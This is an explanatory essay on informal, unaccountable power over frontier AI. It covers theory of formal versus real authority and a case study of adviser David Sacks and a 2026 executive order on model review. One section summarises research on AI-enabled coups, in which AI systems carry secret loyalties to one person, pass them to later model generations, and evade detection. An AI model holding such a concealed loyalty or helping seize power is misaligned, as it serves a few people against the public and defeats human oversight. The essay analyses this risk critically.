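# Informal and unaccountable routes to control over frontier AI

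## What counts as informal control, and why AI raises the stakes

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the projects that build them. Most people with a recognised say over those models hold an office, such as chief executive, director, minister or regulator. Other people shape decisions about the models without holding such an office, or go well beyond the office they have. An adviser may draft the policy that a president signs. An investor may be able to withhold the money a company needs for its next model, and an engineer may be able to change how a model behaves before anyone senior notices. Some of these people answer to nobody who could dismiss them. This kind of power is much older than AI, and economists and political scientists developed most of the vocabulary for it before large language models existed.

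### Formal and real authority

The central distinction, from Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), is between formal authority, which is the right to decide under a law, charter or contract, and real authority, which is effective control over the decision. Those with formal authority often lack real authority. Shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose. A country's president has real authority over only a small share of the executive branch's decisions.

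Their explanation is information. In their model a boss and a subordinate face several possible projects that look identical at the outset, at least one of them very bad for each party. The boss finds out what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e, and each can raise that probability by putting in more effort. An informed boss picks her own favourite, whatever he recommends. If only the subordinate is informed, she approves his proposal, because choosing blind could land her with the bad project. If neither knows anything, nothing happens. Her expected payoff is

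U = E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where B is what her favourite project is worth to her, α is the share of B she can expect from *his* favourite, and g(E) is the cost of informing herself. The expression (1 − E)·e is the probability that the subordinate in effect decides. Suppose she has looked into 20% of the questions on her desk and he has mastered 90% of them. She gets her way on 20%, he gets his on 72%, and the remaining 8% go nowhere. She keeps the right to overrule him on every one.

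Bosses tolerate subordinates having some real authority because close supervision weakens a subordinate's incentive to gather information, since he gets his own way only when his boss has not looked into the matter herself. Aghion and Tirole also list conditions that shift real authority to subordinates even when the boss keeps every formal right: too many matters to attend to, urgent decisions, lenient rules, a reputation for not interfering, and several superiors who share the oversight. A head of government making decisions about frontier AI will often face most of these conditions at once.

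The model fits advisers better than investors, because it assumes the boss can always overrule the subordinate once she knows enough, and that their aims are not too far apart. Someone who owns what the boss needs, or whom she is afraid to dismiss, has leverage that she could not remove by becoming better informed. It is therefore more useful to define an informal position broadly, as any role whose real authority exceeds its formal authority. The holder may have no title, or one that carries little formal authority. US law, for instance, has the "special government employee", an official who works for the government at most 130 days in a year and may keep outside work under adapted ethics rules.

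Some informal positions depend on one patron's trust, and others on a rule that everyone around the office knows but nobody has written into law. Helmke and Levitsky (2004), in *Informal Institutions and Comparative Politics*, warned that scholars who ignore such rules risk missing many of the strongest incentives in politics. Their 2003 working paper, which preceded the article, defines informal institutions as shared and usually unwritten rules that people make, pass on and enforce outside official channels. Taking off a hat in church follows a rule because other people will punish a breach, while taking off a coat in a restaurant is only a habit. In Argentina, the constitution guaranteed Supreme Court justices their tenure, yet everyone expected each incoming government to stack the court, and the justices behaved accordingly. In Mexico, an unwritten norm let the president choose candidates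 for office, a practice known as the *dedazo*, until the norm collapsed in the 1990s.

Helmke and Levitsky classify informal rules by whether the formal rules work and whether the people using the informal rule want the result the formal one would produce.

| | Formal rules work | Formal rules fail |
|---|---|---|
| Compatible aims | Complementary: fills gaps, as the seniority system does in the US Congress | Substitutive: does the job the formal rule was meant to do, as when Mexican parties settled election disputes by private agreement |
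| Conflicting aims | Accommodating: keeps to the letter of the law and defeats its spirit | Competing: following one rule means breaking the other, as with political patronage |

Informal power is not bad by definition. Chile's 1980 constitution created a very strong presidency, but informal habits of consultation kept presidents from using all of its power in the 1990s. Helmke and Levitsky distinguish informal rules from weak institutions. If neither formal nor informal rules bind a president, his conduct reflects only what he can get away with. This distinction affects how long a position lasts. An adviser's standing tends to end with the leader's favour if it depends on that favour, whereas an unwritten rule can pass to the next holder.

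### What accountability requires

Whether a position is informal is a separate question from whether anyone can check the person who holds it. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a "forum", meaning whoever hears the account, such as a superior, a parliament, a court or even a journalist. The actor must explain and justify what he did, the forum must be able to question and judge him, and he must face possible consequences. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* describes a similar three-step division as the usual one in the field.

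Scholars have disagreed about the last condition, and some would count reporting and debate as enough. Bovens holds that the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from volunteering information, though a sanction can work without being used. He reads "consequences" broadly enough to include public disgrace, and the forum need not impose them itself. An audit office, for example, can expose waste and leave parliament to press the minister. Publishing documents does not meet the test, because it obliges no particular body to read or act on them.

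Elections roughly meet all three conditions. Candidates have to defend their record, opponents and voters can challenge it, and voters can remove them. But voters cast a single vote on everything, and only every few years, so any one decision about AI has very little influence on how they vote.

A term limit removes good and bad officials on the same date, without anyone having to give reasons or judge their performance. This makes it a useful backstop when voters have been misled or courts have given way. But an official who cannot run again has less to fear from voters. Helmke and Levitsky report that Costa Rica's ban on legislative re-election left legislators with no electoral reason to help constituents, and the parties had to restore an incentive through unofficial districts and blacklists.

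A company board can demand explanations from the chief executive, question them, and fire him, but it may have little information with which to judge him. Aghion and Tirole note that directors who get involved only when the papers arrive usually have to approve the annual report.

Elections, fixed terms and dismissal apply to people who hold an office. Nobody votes on a donor, a friend of the president has no term to expire, and a board cannot dismiss a lender. An unaccountable position is a role, formal or informal, whose holder need not answer to anyone able to sanction or remove them. An adviser whom the president can drop at any time has an informal role but answers to the president. A founder with a permanent majority of the votes may answer to nobody despite holding a formal position.

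### What there is to control

"Control of AI" is too vague to test. It covers at least six things, and a person may have a lot of one and none of another.

- Money and computing power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) cites an estimate that the largest training run would cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027. Anyone who can supply or withhold capital, chips or data centres affects who stays at the frontier.
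- Model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model. Whoever holds them can run the model and modify it, for example by training away its refusals.
- Training goals. Developers write a model spec, a document that describes how a model should behave, and train the model to follow it. An operator can add a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before any user writes to it.
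- Release decisions. Companies use models internally before the public gets them, so whoever sets the date also sets the length of the insiders' head start.
- Access. Staff may use versions with few safety restrictions while customers get a more limited one, and someone decides who belongs in which group.
- State rules, including regulation, mandatory tests, and the contracts under which governments buy AI.

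Several of these can rest with a technical gatekeeper, a person whose access or expertise lets them change an AI system or decide who may use it. This person may have a low rank in the organisation.

For each item, it helps to distinguish access, influence and control. Access means being present at meetings or having an account on the internal model. Influence means that the person's actions changed a decision. Control means that the person could settle the decision despite opposition. Journalists writing about powerful people tend to prove that their subjects had access but imply that they had control. UK merger law also recognizes degrees of control, and "material influence" over a company's policy is the lowest degree that can bring a deal under review.

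### The argument that a few people could act alone

Rulers have always depended on other people's work. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar start from that fact in *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), published with Forethought, a research organisation that studies AI strategy. A dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and a workforce, and any of them can stall, leak or refuse. Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. But a coup can succeed with few helpers. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and in some historical cases a few battalions were enough because the plotters kept other forces out of it.

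AI could do the helpers' work. This argument concerns systems that surpass top human experts at weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking. AI had not reached that level as of April 2025. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of such a system, with robots for the physical tasks. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) similarly argues that automating key state functions could reduce the human support someone needs to seize or consolidate power.

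Developers could train an AI civil service to put the law above any official, so replacing people with AI does not by itself give a usurper control of their work. Forethought worries that developers may instead build in what it calls singular loyalty, which is open obedience to one person or a small group. Leaders have ordinary reasons to want obedient systems, whether or not they have ever thought of a coup. A commander-in-chief, for example, can fairly claim that military systems should follow his orders. It is also hard to write a rule for a constitutional crisis, when the authorities disagree about what the law is, and a war would leave less time to write one. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority.

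If open loyalty meets too much resistance, an AI system could instead be given a secret loyalty, a concealed disposition to serve one person's or group's interests. Forethought imagines a chief executive who has already replaced his researchers with obedient AI. He tells these systems to build the loyalty into the next generation. Each generation passes it to the next, and eventually the army buys equipment that descends from them. Researchers have trained models with hidden behaviour as a demonstration, but Forethought judged in 2025 that doing this to a prominent system unnoticed would be very difficult because it took a lot of technical work. Automated AI research would remove that obstacle. Forethought leaves open whether detection methods will improve as fast.

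Both kinds of loyalty matter most once governments and armies rely on AI. Exclusive access, where only a few people can use the strongest capabilities, is dangerous even before that. Rising costs, faster progress at the leading company, or a government merger of the leading projects could reduce the number of projects. Fewer people might have access within each project, too. Companies have good safety reasons to keep dangerous capabilities from the public and even from most staff, but a chief executive or head of state may be able to demand an exemption. Someone with far better hacking and planning tools than everyone else could break into military systems, find the weak points in a constitution, or have automated factories build weapons in secret.

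The three reinforce one another. In Forethought's composite story, the fictional Dr. Nathan Reeves runs a centralised US project in 2030. He replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him, follows his private AI adviser's suggestion to make all later systems secretly loyal to him, and eventually has combat robots surround the White House.

Centuries of history show that rulers depend on helpers, but the rest of the argument is a forecast, and Forethought calls the risk "alarmingly high" without putting a number on it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rightly says that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe, and that an argument for catastrophe has to explain why the available means of correction fail. Forethought tries to do this by arguing that auditors may have weaker AI than the people they audit, and that the employees who might have objected may be gone.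 The argument seems weakest on how large the lead would be and how long it would last. If rivals reach the same capabilities within a few months, exclusive access does not last, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that the spread of capabilities could help preserve checks on power.

### Power that concentrates without a coup

Hadshar has also described a slower route that doesn't require anyone to seize power by force. Her 2025 profile for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, *Extreme power concentration*, describes three processes, each of which makes the others easier. The first is outright power grabs. The second is the accumulation of wealth, since AI could make its owners rich enough to sway or bypass institutions. The third is damage to people's ability to understand what is going on, whether because someone causes it deliberately or because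 events move too fast.

She described the result in a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. In her scenario, the United States still holds elections, but parties increasingly automate candidate selection with biased AI systems run by large technology companies, so the chosen candidates approve of those companies. Nobody has a job, and the candidate who promises the best handouts wins. Voters accept this because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a small group decides foreign policy, investment and what people hear about both. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who conducted the interview, summarised the worry as checks that still exist on paper but no longer have much effect.

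AI could take away the leverage people get from their labour, which nearly everyone can now sell or withhold and nobody can confiscate. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that the Industrial Revolution helped democracy because a country gained from having an educated and free population, and that AI could reverse this. If governments drew most of their revenue from AI companies, they would lose a self-interested reason to keep citizens content, and a strike would not halt production.

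One invented case in Hadshar's profile is especially close to informal control. A company called Apex AI holds three of the nine seats on a government council that oversees all American AI development. It also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex control of 60% of the country's AI computing power, the council's economic models predict collapse and the proposal is dropped, so Apex doesn't need the other six votes. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the boss's own chance of being informed is close to zero, because everything she could consult comes from the subordinate, Apex.

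Hadshar presents the story as stylised, and her profile calls interference with public understanding the least studied of the three processes. She also said in the interview that if AI never advanced beyond its late-2025 level, she would expect only moderate concentration of power, of the kind that has occurred before. Her profile lists reasons why power might stay spread out: AI research may not speed itself up much, competition may put strong models in many hands, and those already in power will fight newcomers. Remedies can also move power instead of reducing it. Government oversight of AI companies, for example, makes a company coup harder but gives officials more power to abuse.

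The gradual account is less dramatic than the coup account and harder to test. Unlike a coup, a slow loss of control has no specific date, and at each stage it can look like ordinary lobbying and procurement.

### If the likeliest plotters already hold office

An obvious objection to focusing on informal roles is that advisers and donors matter little, and that attention belongs on presidents and chief executives. Forethought names heads of state, leaders of frontier AI projects and military officials as the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup, and nearly all of them hold formal office. It adds that someone could insert secret loyalties into AI systems on behalf of a government official, a senior employee or a foreign adversary, but it rates company executives as the greater danger.

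Much of that is right. Commanding an army or signing an emergency order requires holding office, or at least the cooperation of someone who does. Forethought's argument doesn't support the idea that an outside adviser is the most likely dictator. But informal roles still matter, for reasons that can be drawn from the same argument.

Officeholders in these scenarios mostly exceed their formal authority. A chief executive's right to run the company doesn't include planting hidden loyalties in AI systems that the army will buy. When he does so, his real authority exceeds his formal authority, which by definition makes his position informal. A title can hide the problem because people assume that the usual checks on it are working.

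A plan also depends more on each helper when it needs fewer of them. A plan that needs 10,000 people doesn't depend on any particular one. If AI cuts the number to five, each of the five can stop the plan, and any of them might be able to take it over. The person who manages access to the model weights then has more power over the plan than a general used to have, and is also one of the last remaining checks on it if they refuse to help.

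Most decisions about AI fall well short of a coup. Which country gets the chips, which agency tests the models and which bill dies in committee all affect who will later have exclusive access. People without office can influence these decisions much more easily than they can gain control of an army, and elections, term limits and boards were not designed to constrain them. How far they can go depends largely on where their power comes from. An adviser who relies entirely on a president's favour can lose all influence in an afternoon, much faster than someone who owns the data centres could.

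### Four questions for any case

Claims that someone secretly runs AI policy, or an AI company, are easy to make. Four questions help to test them.

1. What is the source of leverage? It may be information that the boss lacks, a patron's trust, money, ownership, technical access or fear. The answer usually indicates what would end the power.
2. What is the formal limit? A statute, charter, contract or job description sets out what the person may decide. Without that baseline nobody can tell whether real authority exceeds it.
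3. Who could remove the person, and at what cost? A right of dismissal that would wreck the company or the government if anyone used it is worth less than it looks.
4. How good is the evidence? Charters and signed orders establish formal powers. For real authority, messages from the time of the decision and sworn testimony are better than anonymous accounts, and the bare fact that someone benefited is weakest of all.

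The question of evidence is the hardest to answer well. Helmke and Levitsky point out that it is hard to identify who makes informal rules, because they are made less publicly than laws. Under the test they offer, informal rules explain an outcome only if the formal rules alone would have led to a different one. Political scientists can sometimes make that comparison across countries. With a single adviser or investor, there is only one course of events, so the best substitute is a reversal, where documents show that a decision was heading one way until the person stepped in.

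## David Sacks: an AI adviser inside and outside the White House

David Sacks is a venture capitalist who co-founded the investment firm Craft Ventures and co-hosts the technology podcast *All-In*. In December 2024 Donald Trump, then president-elect, named him White House "AI and crypto czar", an advisory post he held until late March 2026. He has since co-chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), which can only recommend policy. He lost most of his formal standing in the move. Two months later he reportedly telephoned Trump on the morning Trump was due to sign an executive order on frontier AI, and the signing did not take place.

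As an official, Sacks helped shape most of the administration's AI policy but did not control it. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile profile by a watchdog group, credits him with co-writing the White House AI Action Plan and playing a leading part in loosening limits on chip sales abroad, including a deal with the United Arab Emirates. He also pressed for the December 2025 order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. According to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), the idea failed the first few times he raised it, and OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for the same thing for months.

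### How the 130-day limit works

Sacks joined the government as an unpaid special government employee. Such employees are limited to 130 days of work in any 365 consecutive days. Under guidance from the Office of Government Ethics, which interprets ethics law for the executive branch, a day counts if the employee is paid for it or does more than trivial work. Two hours of official calls on a Saturday would count as a full day.

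Special government employees face looser rules because their service is meant to be short. Unlike regular federal employees, they may take private pay for government work, so Sacks could remain a general partner at Craft while he advised the president.

In September 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren and seven other members of Congress asked Sacks whether he had exceeded the 130-day limit. In their letter, which Senator Warren's office (2025) published, they calculated that he would have reached day 130 on 29 May if he had worked every calendar day since the inauguration, and on 25 July if he had worked every business day. They sent the letter on the administration's 167th business day, so he could have complied only if he had done no official work on at least 37 of those days. Craft had said that he split his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit. The White House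 said that he counted only the days on which he worked as czar.

Both replies are consistent with the rule, but outsiders could not check them because the number of days was not public. Warren and her colleagues asked for a list of the days, the name of whoever was tracking them, and whether Sacks took meetings or answered official emails while in California. The last question matters because days on which he did so also count under the rule. As the senior member of the minority party on the Senate Banking Committee, Warren could ask the questions publicly but could not compel an answer.

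The limit is also weaker than it sounds. A person's status depends on how many days the government expects him to serve, so it rests partly on a forecast by the office that wants to hire him. The 365-day window rolls forward, so Sacks's first days in office began dropping out of the count in January 2026. Someone who works two or three days a week can stay for years without breaking the rule.

### What the waivers allowed, and what he sold

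A criminal statute bars federal officials from taking part personally and substantially in a particular matter that they know will directly and predictably affect their own finances. Officials promise to obey this rule in agreements published by the Office of Government Ethics, which list whose interests also count as the official's own: those of his spouse, his minor children, his general partners and any organisation in which he is a partner or employee. For Sacks, these included Craft's portfolio. An official may take part in such a matter if he gets a written waiver beforehand.

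Sacks received two waivers in March 2025, according to the New York Times investigation *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends* (2025). In them, the White House stated that he had sold or was selling most of his crypto and AI assets, and that the rest was "not so substantial" as to influence his government service. The first waiver, dated 5 March, cleared him to work on crypto regulation directly related to his own holdings, as Jacobin's *Trump’s Crypto-Invested AI Czar Cleared to Oversee Crypto* (2025) reported. The second did the same for AI.

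*U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025) reports that Sacks and Craft sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings, of which at least $85 million was his own. He also sold stakes in Amazon, Meta and Elon Musk's company xAI, and began selling his interests in about 90 venture capital funds. But he and Craft kept more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI.

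Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that these were "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous or objective analysis. She compared them to a presidential pardon in advance, since the White House was in effect promising not to prosecute conduct that would normally break the conflict-of-interest law. Sacks replied on his podcast that he had divested hundreds of millions of dollars in promising ventures, and that the job had "cost me a lot of money". He added that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers and found no conflict in his firm's investments. A person close to him told the journalist Connie Loizos, for *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* (July 2025), that Craft now had to clear every AI and crypto deal with White House ethics staff.

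The sales answer part of the criticism. Sacks gave up a lot, but Clark's complaint is about the holdings he kept and the fact that the White House, which wanted to employ him, was the one that judged them harmless. Clearing new deals doesn't address the old holdings either. But owning shares that a policy might lift is not evidence that he chose the policy for that reason, and he had argued for light regulation whether or not he had investments at stake. Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist and one of Sacks's fiercest opponents on AI, told NPR that the conflicts bothered him less than Sacks's judgement.

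### What he gave up in March 2026

Trump's order restarting PCAST in early 2025 had already designated Sacks as a co-chair, alongside the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. The council then had no members for about a year. The White House named the first 13 on 25 March 2026, as Sacks was leaving his job as czar.

PCAST members are volunteers from outside the federal government who write reports and recommend policy. They cannot issue rules, spend public money or instruct agencies, and the president may ignore their advice. *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) identifies one university scientist on the council, the physicist John Martinis. The other members include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of AMD, Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of Oracle, the Google co-founder Sergey Brin, the investor Marc Andreessen, and David Friedberg, who co-hosts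 *All-In* with Sacks. In Trump's first term, eight of the 15 people who served on the council were university scientists, and only two were chief executives. The council can have up to 24 members, so later appointments could change the balance.

When Sacks stepped down as czar, he could no longer act for the White House by drafting orders as the responsible official or negotiating with foreign governments on the president's behalf. He was also freed from the job's constraints. The 130-day cap no longer applied to him as czar, he no longer needed the waivers for that work, and Craft's duty to clear its deals had existed only because of his government role. A private citizen may own AI companies and still give the president his opinion on AI regulation. Federal law restricts former officials who lobby their old colleagues on someone else's behalf, but it does not stop them from giving their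 own views.

Sacks's seat on PCAST may restore some of his duties. The government often appoints members of expert councils as special government employees. If he is appointed this way, the conflict-of-interest rule would cover his council work, but it is much harder to apply to informal advice, such as a phone call.

Sacks kept his access to Trump after the change. In September 2026, *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) still described him as a powerful outside adviser who could reach the president directly.

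### The draft order on frontier models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release its new model, Mythos, to the public, because hackers could use it to find and exploit security flaws. The announcement unsettled an administration that had come to office opposed to AI regulation. In May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested that the government might vet models much as the Food and Drug Administration vets medicines. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, responded on social media that the president was not in the business of "picking winners and losers".

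The idea of compulsory approval had already lost ground by then. On 8 May Bloomberg Government's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026) described a draft order that would stop short of it. The later draft, which appears in full in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, set up a voluntary procedure:

1. Several agencies would design classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models".
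2. A developer could ask whether its model qualified.
3. If it did, the developer could give the government access for up to 90 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government would choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure could fix their systems early.

Another clause said that nothing in the section authorised a mandatory licence or permit for new AI models. Much of the rest directed agencies to improve their own cyber defences. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) judged it about as modest a written intervention in frontier AI as the federal government could make.

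They also took the drawbacks seriously. A company that takes part ships later than a rival that doesn't. Officials who help choose the trusted partners can favour some firms over others on the basis of a secret test. A voluntary scheme can also become the template for a compulsory one.

The text counts the 90 days back from release to trusted partners, though most news reports described them as a period before public release. Partners normally get access first, so the delay for ordinary customers could have been longer than 90 days. However, companies would not necessarily have waited the full 90 days. One person told the Washington Post that companies were expected to commit to roughly two weeks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump delays executive order on AI oversight hours before planned signing* (2026).

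### 20 and 21 May 2026

Kratsios, the staff secretary Will Scharf and the national cyber director Sean Cairncross, who had all worked on the order, briefed Sacks on it in advance, early that week. He told them he could live with it but wanted a shorter window, according to a Washington Post story that ran elsewhere as *Silicon override* (2026). The White House began sharing details with the industry on the evening of Tuesday 19 May, E&E News reported in *Trump’s big AI order could land as soon as Thursday*. Some companies wanted 14 days instead of 90.

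Politico's *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026) gives the fullest account of the next two days. The table combines it with the other accounts.

| When | What happened | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 20 May | The White House invites the heads of AI companies to a signing the next afternoon. Officials are still discussing some details. | One anonymous person for the timing of the invitations, another for the discussions (The Philadelphia Inquirer) |
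| Wednesday night | Internal talks run late. Sacks begins to object that voluntary review could one day become compulsory. | An anonymous federal official on the talks (*Silicon override*); an anonymous senior White House official on Sacks (Cai and colleagues) |
| Thursday 21 May, morning | Sacks telephones Trump without telling White House staff. | The same senior White House official (Cai and colleagues) |
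| Thursday, about three hours before the ceremony | The White House calls it off, with some executives already in the air. | Frazier and Rozenshtein; the notice to guests |
| Thursday, before the planned signing | Trump tells reporters in the Oval Office that he has postponed the order. | On the record |
| Thursday afternoon | Trump speaks to Musk and Zuckerberg, then tells his staff that the order cannot go forward. | One anonymous person (*Silicon override*); others put these calls earlier |

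Sacks reportedly told Trump that companies were already cooperating with the government, and that reviews would slow them down and help China catch up. He also argued that the order could delay small updates to existing models, and that a future administration could abuse the system. The officials who had drafted the order replied that ninety days was a maximum, that minor updates would not have to wait, and that the order would not bind a later president anyway.

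That last answer is only partly convincing. A future president could impose compulsory review without this order, but it would be easier with tests, staff and habits of cooperation already in place. Sacks reasonably feared that a voluntary system could become compulsory. But that fear was also a reason to oppose almost any system, since he objected to this draft even though it contained an explicit disclaimer against licensing.

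Accounts conflict over whether Musk, who had by then left his government role, and Zuckerberg influenced Trump's decision. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* reports that both men spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, early enough to have affected the decision. Semafor, citing unnamed people, reported that Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks persuaded the White House to call off the order. Musk wrote on X that this was false, that he still didn't know what was in the order, and that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. Meta also said that Zuckerberg spoke to Trump only after Trump had declined to sign, according to The Jakarta Post (2026).

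Both denials come from people with a stake in the matter, but they are on the record and fit the Post's sequence, which puts the calls on Thursday afternoon. The evidence that Musk or Zuckerberg stopped the ceremony is therefore weak. They could still have turned a postponement into a firmer decision, since the Post's source says Trump spoke to Musk and Zuckerberg before telling his staff that the order could not proceed.

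### The order Trump signed on 2 June

Trump discussed the order with his staff and Sacks on Monday 1 June, and signed a version the next day without a ceremony, 12 days after the cancelled one. The official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), keeps the draft's title, the NSA director's role and the clause against mandatory licensing. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, called the two versions nearly identical. The only substantive change is that the window before release to trusted partners fell from 90 days to 30. The signed version also names the secretary of commerce as the channel through which the government's standards institute takes part, and otherwise differs only in minor wording.

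Of the provisions later credited to Sacks, only the 30-day window changed after his call. An unnamed source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credited him with securing that window, a voluntary framework when others wanted a compulsory one, and a limit to advanced models. Axios also reported that he and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, had pushed for the language against licensing. But the May draft was already voluntary and confined to covered frontier models, and it contained the licensing clause almost word for word. Sacks may have won those points earlier in the spring or defended them against a late challenge.

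The importance of the cut is debatable. Participation is voluntary, and 30 days, like 90, is only a maximum, so the legal difference is slight. In practice, a published figure becomes the standard for good behaviour, and a developer that offered two weeks under a 90-day rule might look uncooperative. Long windows are also more likely to overlap. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent three-month period in which companies released six models, and they doubt that the government's testing centre has enough staff to handle that many. The 30-day limit was a compromise, about twice as long as the industry had asked for.

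### Did the call change the decision?

The evidence of informal influence is unusually strong in this case. The order had been drafted, the invitations sent and the companies briefed when Sacks, who had seemed content, objected. Within hours the president withdrew the order, and the later version was closer to what Sacks wanted. The best available test of influence in a single case is whether a decision is reversed after the person objects, and this sequence comes close to meeting it.

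The main alternative explanation is Trump himself. One of Axios's sources said the chief reason for the delay was that he "just hates regulation". He told reporters that he feared the order would be a "blocker" and weaken America's lead over China, and he had scrapped President Biden's AI order in his first weeks in office. Some White House officials had also resisted the 90-day timeline before Sacks called, and Semafor's sources said he had sympathisers in the National Economic Council and the vice president's office. Four people told Politico that the delay was also partly due to chief executives being unable to come at a day's notice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all planned to send someone more junior.

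Trump's dislike of regulation cannot fully explain what happened, because he disliked it just as much on Wednesday, when the White House was sending out invitations. He may not have looked closely at the text until someone he trusted gave him a reason to. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the staff had real authority because they were better informed and their busy superior was about to approve what they had prepared. The call took that authority from them, returning some to Trump and giving some to the man who had chosen which objections Trump heard.

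OpenAI and Anthropic had both indicated that they favoured the voluntary system, according to Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, and both had received official briefings. They were the companies with the most at stake, but they did not get their way on 21 May. It is therefore too simple to say that the industry killed the order, and Sacks can't have been speaking for the whole industry when he passed on its concerns. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted the order signed. Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had written to demand something stricter, and a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, found that 79% of Republican voters favoured testing models before release.

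All accounts of what Sacks said, and when, come from anonymous sources. He did not respond to Politico. The official who said that he "derailed it" worked in a White House whose staff he had just embarrassed, and whoever listed his gains for Axios in June may have wanted to flatter him. The same few people may have talked to every outlet, so several reports do not amount to several confirmations. Details also change between reports. Axios quoted an unnamed source as saying the order was "just something doomers wanted", but Lennett's later article attributes the remark to Sacks.

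Sacks's call probably caused the postponement. It is also fairly likely that he was the main reason the window shrank to 30 days, since he had asked for a shorter one before anything was cancelled. There is little sign that he could override Trump or the rest of the administration. He reportedly "hated" the order, but it was in force less than two weeks later.

### The defence of an open line

Kush Desai, a White House spokesman, told Basu that Trump has always listened to a range of experts. He said the Biden administration had castigated tech leaders, and that Trump's "open line of communication with tech leaders" was a major reason why America's technological lead had grown. He offered no evidence that it had helped to widen the lead. But a president does benefit from hearing a range of experts, because the officials who write an order are badly placed to see its flaws and could more easily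 manage a president who heard only from them.

Frazier and Rozenshtein object that there is no reliable process for settling disagreements, so AI policy comes to depend on whoever spoke to the president last. They add that stopping the order would not have kept the government out of AI, because officials were already getting access to models through back channels on terms they set case by case. According to press reports that Kahn cites, the White House had indeed blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, without any published rule, so the informal licensing system that some people feared already existed.

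Nobody outside the White House can do much about Sacks's role. Congress can question a special government employee about his days worked and his waivers, as Warren did, but a friend of the president has no days or waivers to ask about. Trump could remove Sacks from PCAST or stop taking his calls, and in September 2026 he announced that he would appoint a new AI czar, who would have the formal standing that Sacks gave up. But Trump also has reasons to keep listening to Sacks, who has a popular podcast and a network of wealthy investors. Sacks has also endorsed a campaign group with more than $100 million to spend on the midterm elections, and Trump's party may need that money.

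## The US AI testing centre and the intelligence chief who leads AI policy

Sacks kept his influence over AI policy after he left office. Most of the other people who shaped that policy in 2026 did hold government posts, but often ones with little formal connection to AI. The Treasury secretary took complaints about a model's safety, and in October Trump put his director of national intelligence in charge of AI policy. The staff who test the models seem to have had less say than either official.

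### The testing centre on paper

The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. The Biden administration set it up, and leading developers agreed to share details of their models with it. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026, when Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

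Earlier in 2026 the Commerce Department announced that frontier developers had agreed to let the centre test models before release, Frazier and Rozenshtein note. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that by October the department's reviews had covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Taking part is voluntary, and the centre cannot stop a release. The NSA director, not the centre, decides which models fall under the June 2026 executive order.

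The centre's findings are its only leverage, so it matters a great deal who receives them. If its staff discover that a model can break into a power company's network, someone with more authority has to read the result and act on it.

### An informal line to the White House

The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, carried by ABC News, 2026). The claim comes from two former government officials who knew about the discussions and spoke anonymously to protect current staff. They produced no document, and the story does not identify the office. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre.

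The government hired a director for the testing centre in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST has also served as acting director. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems were performing, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart.

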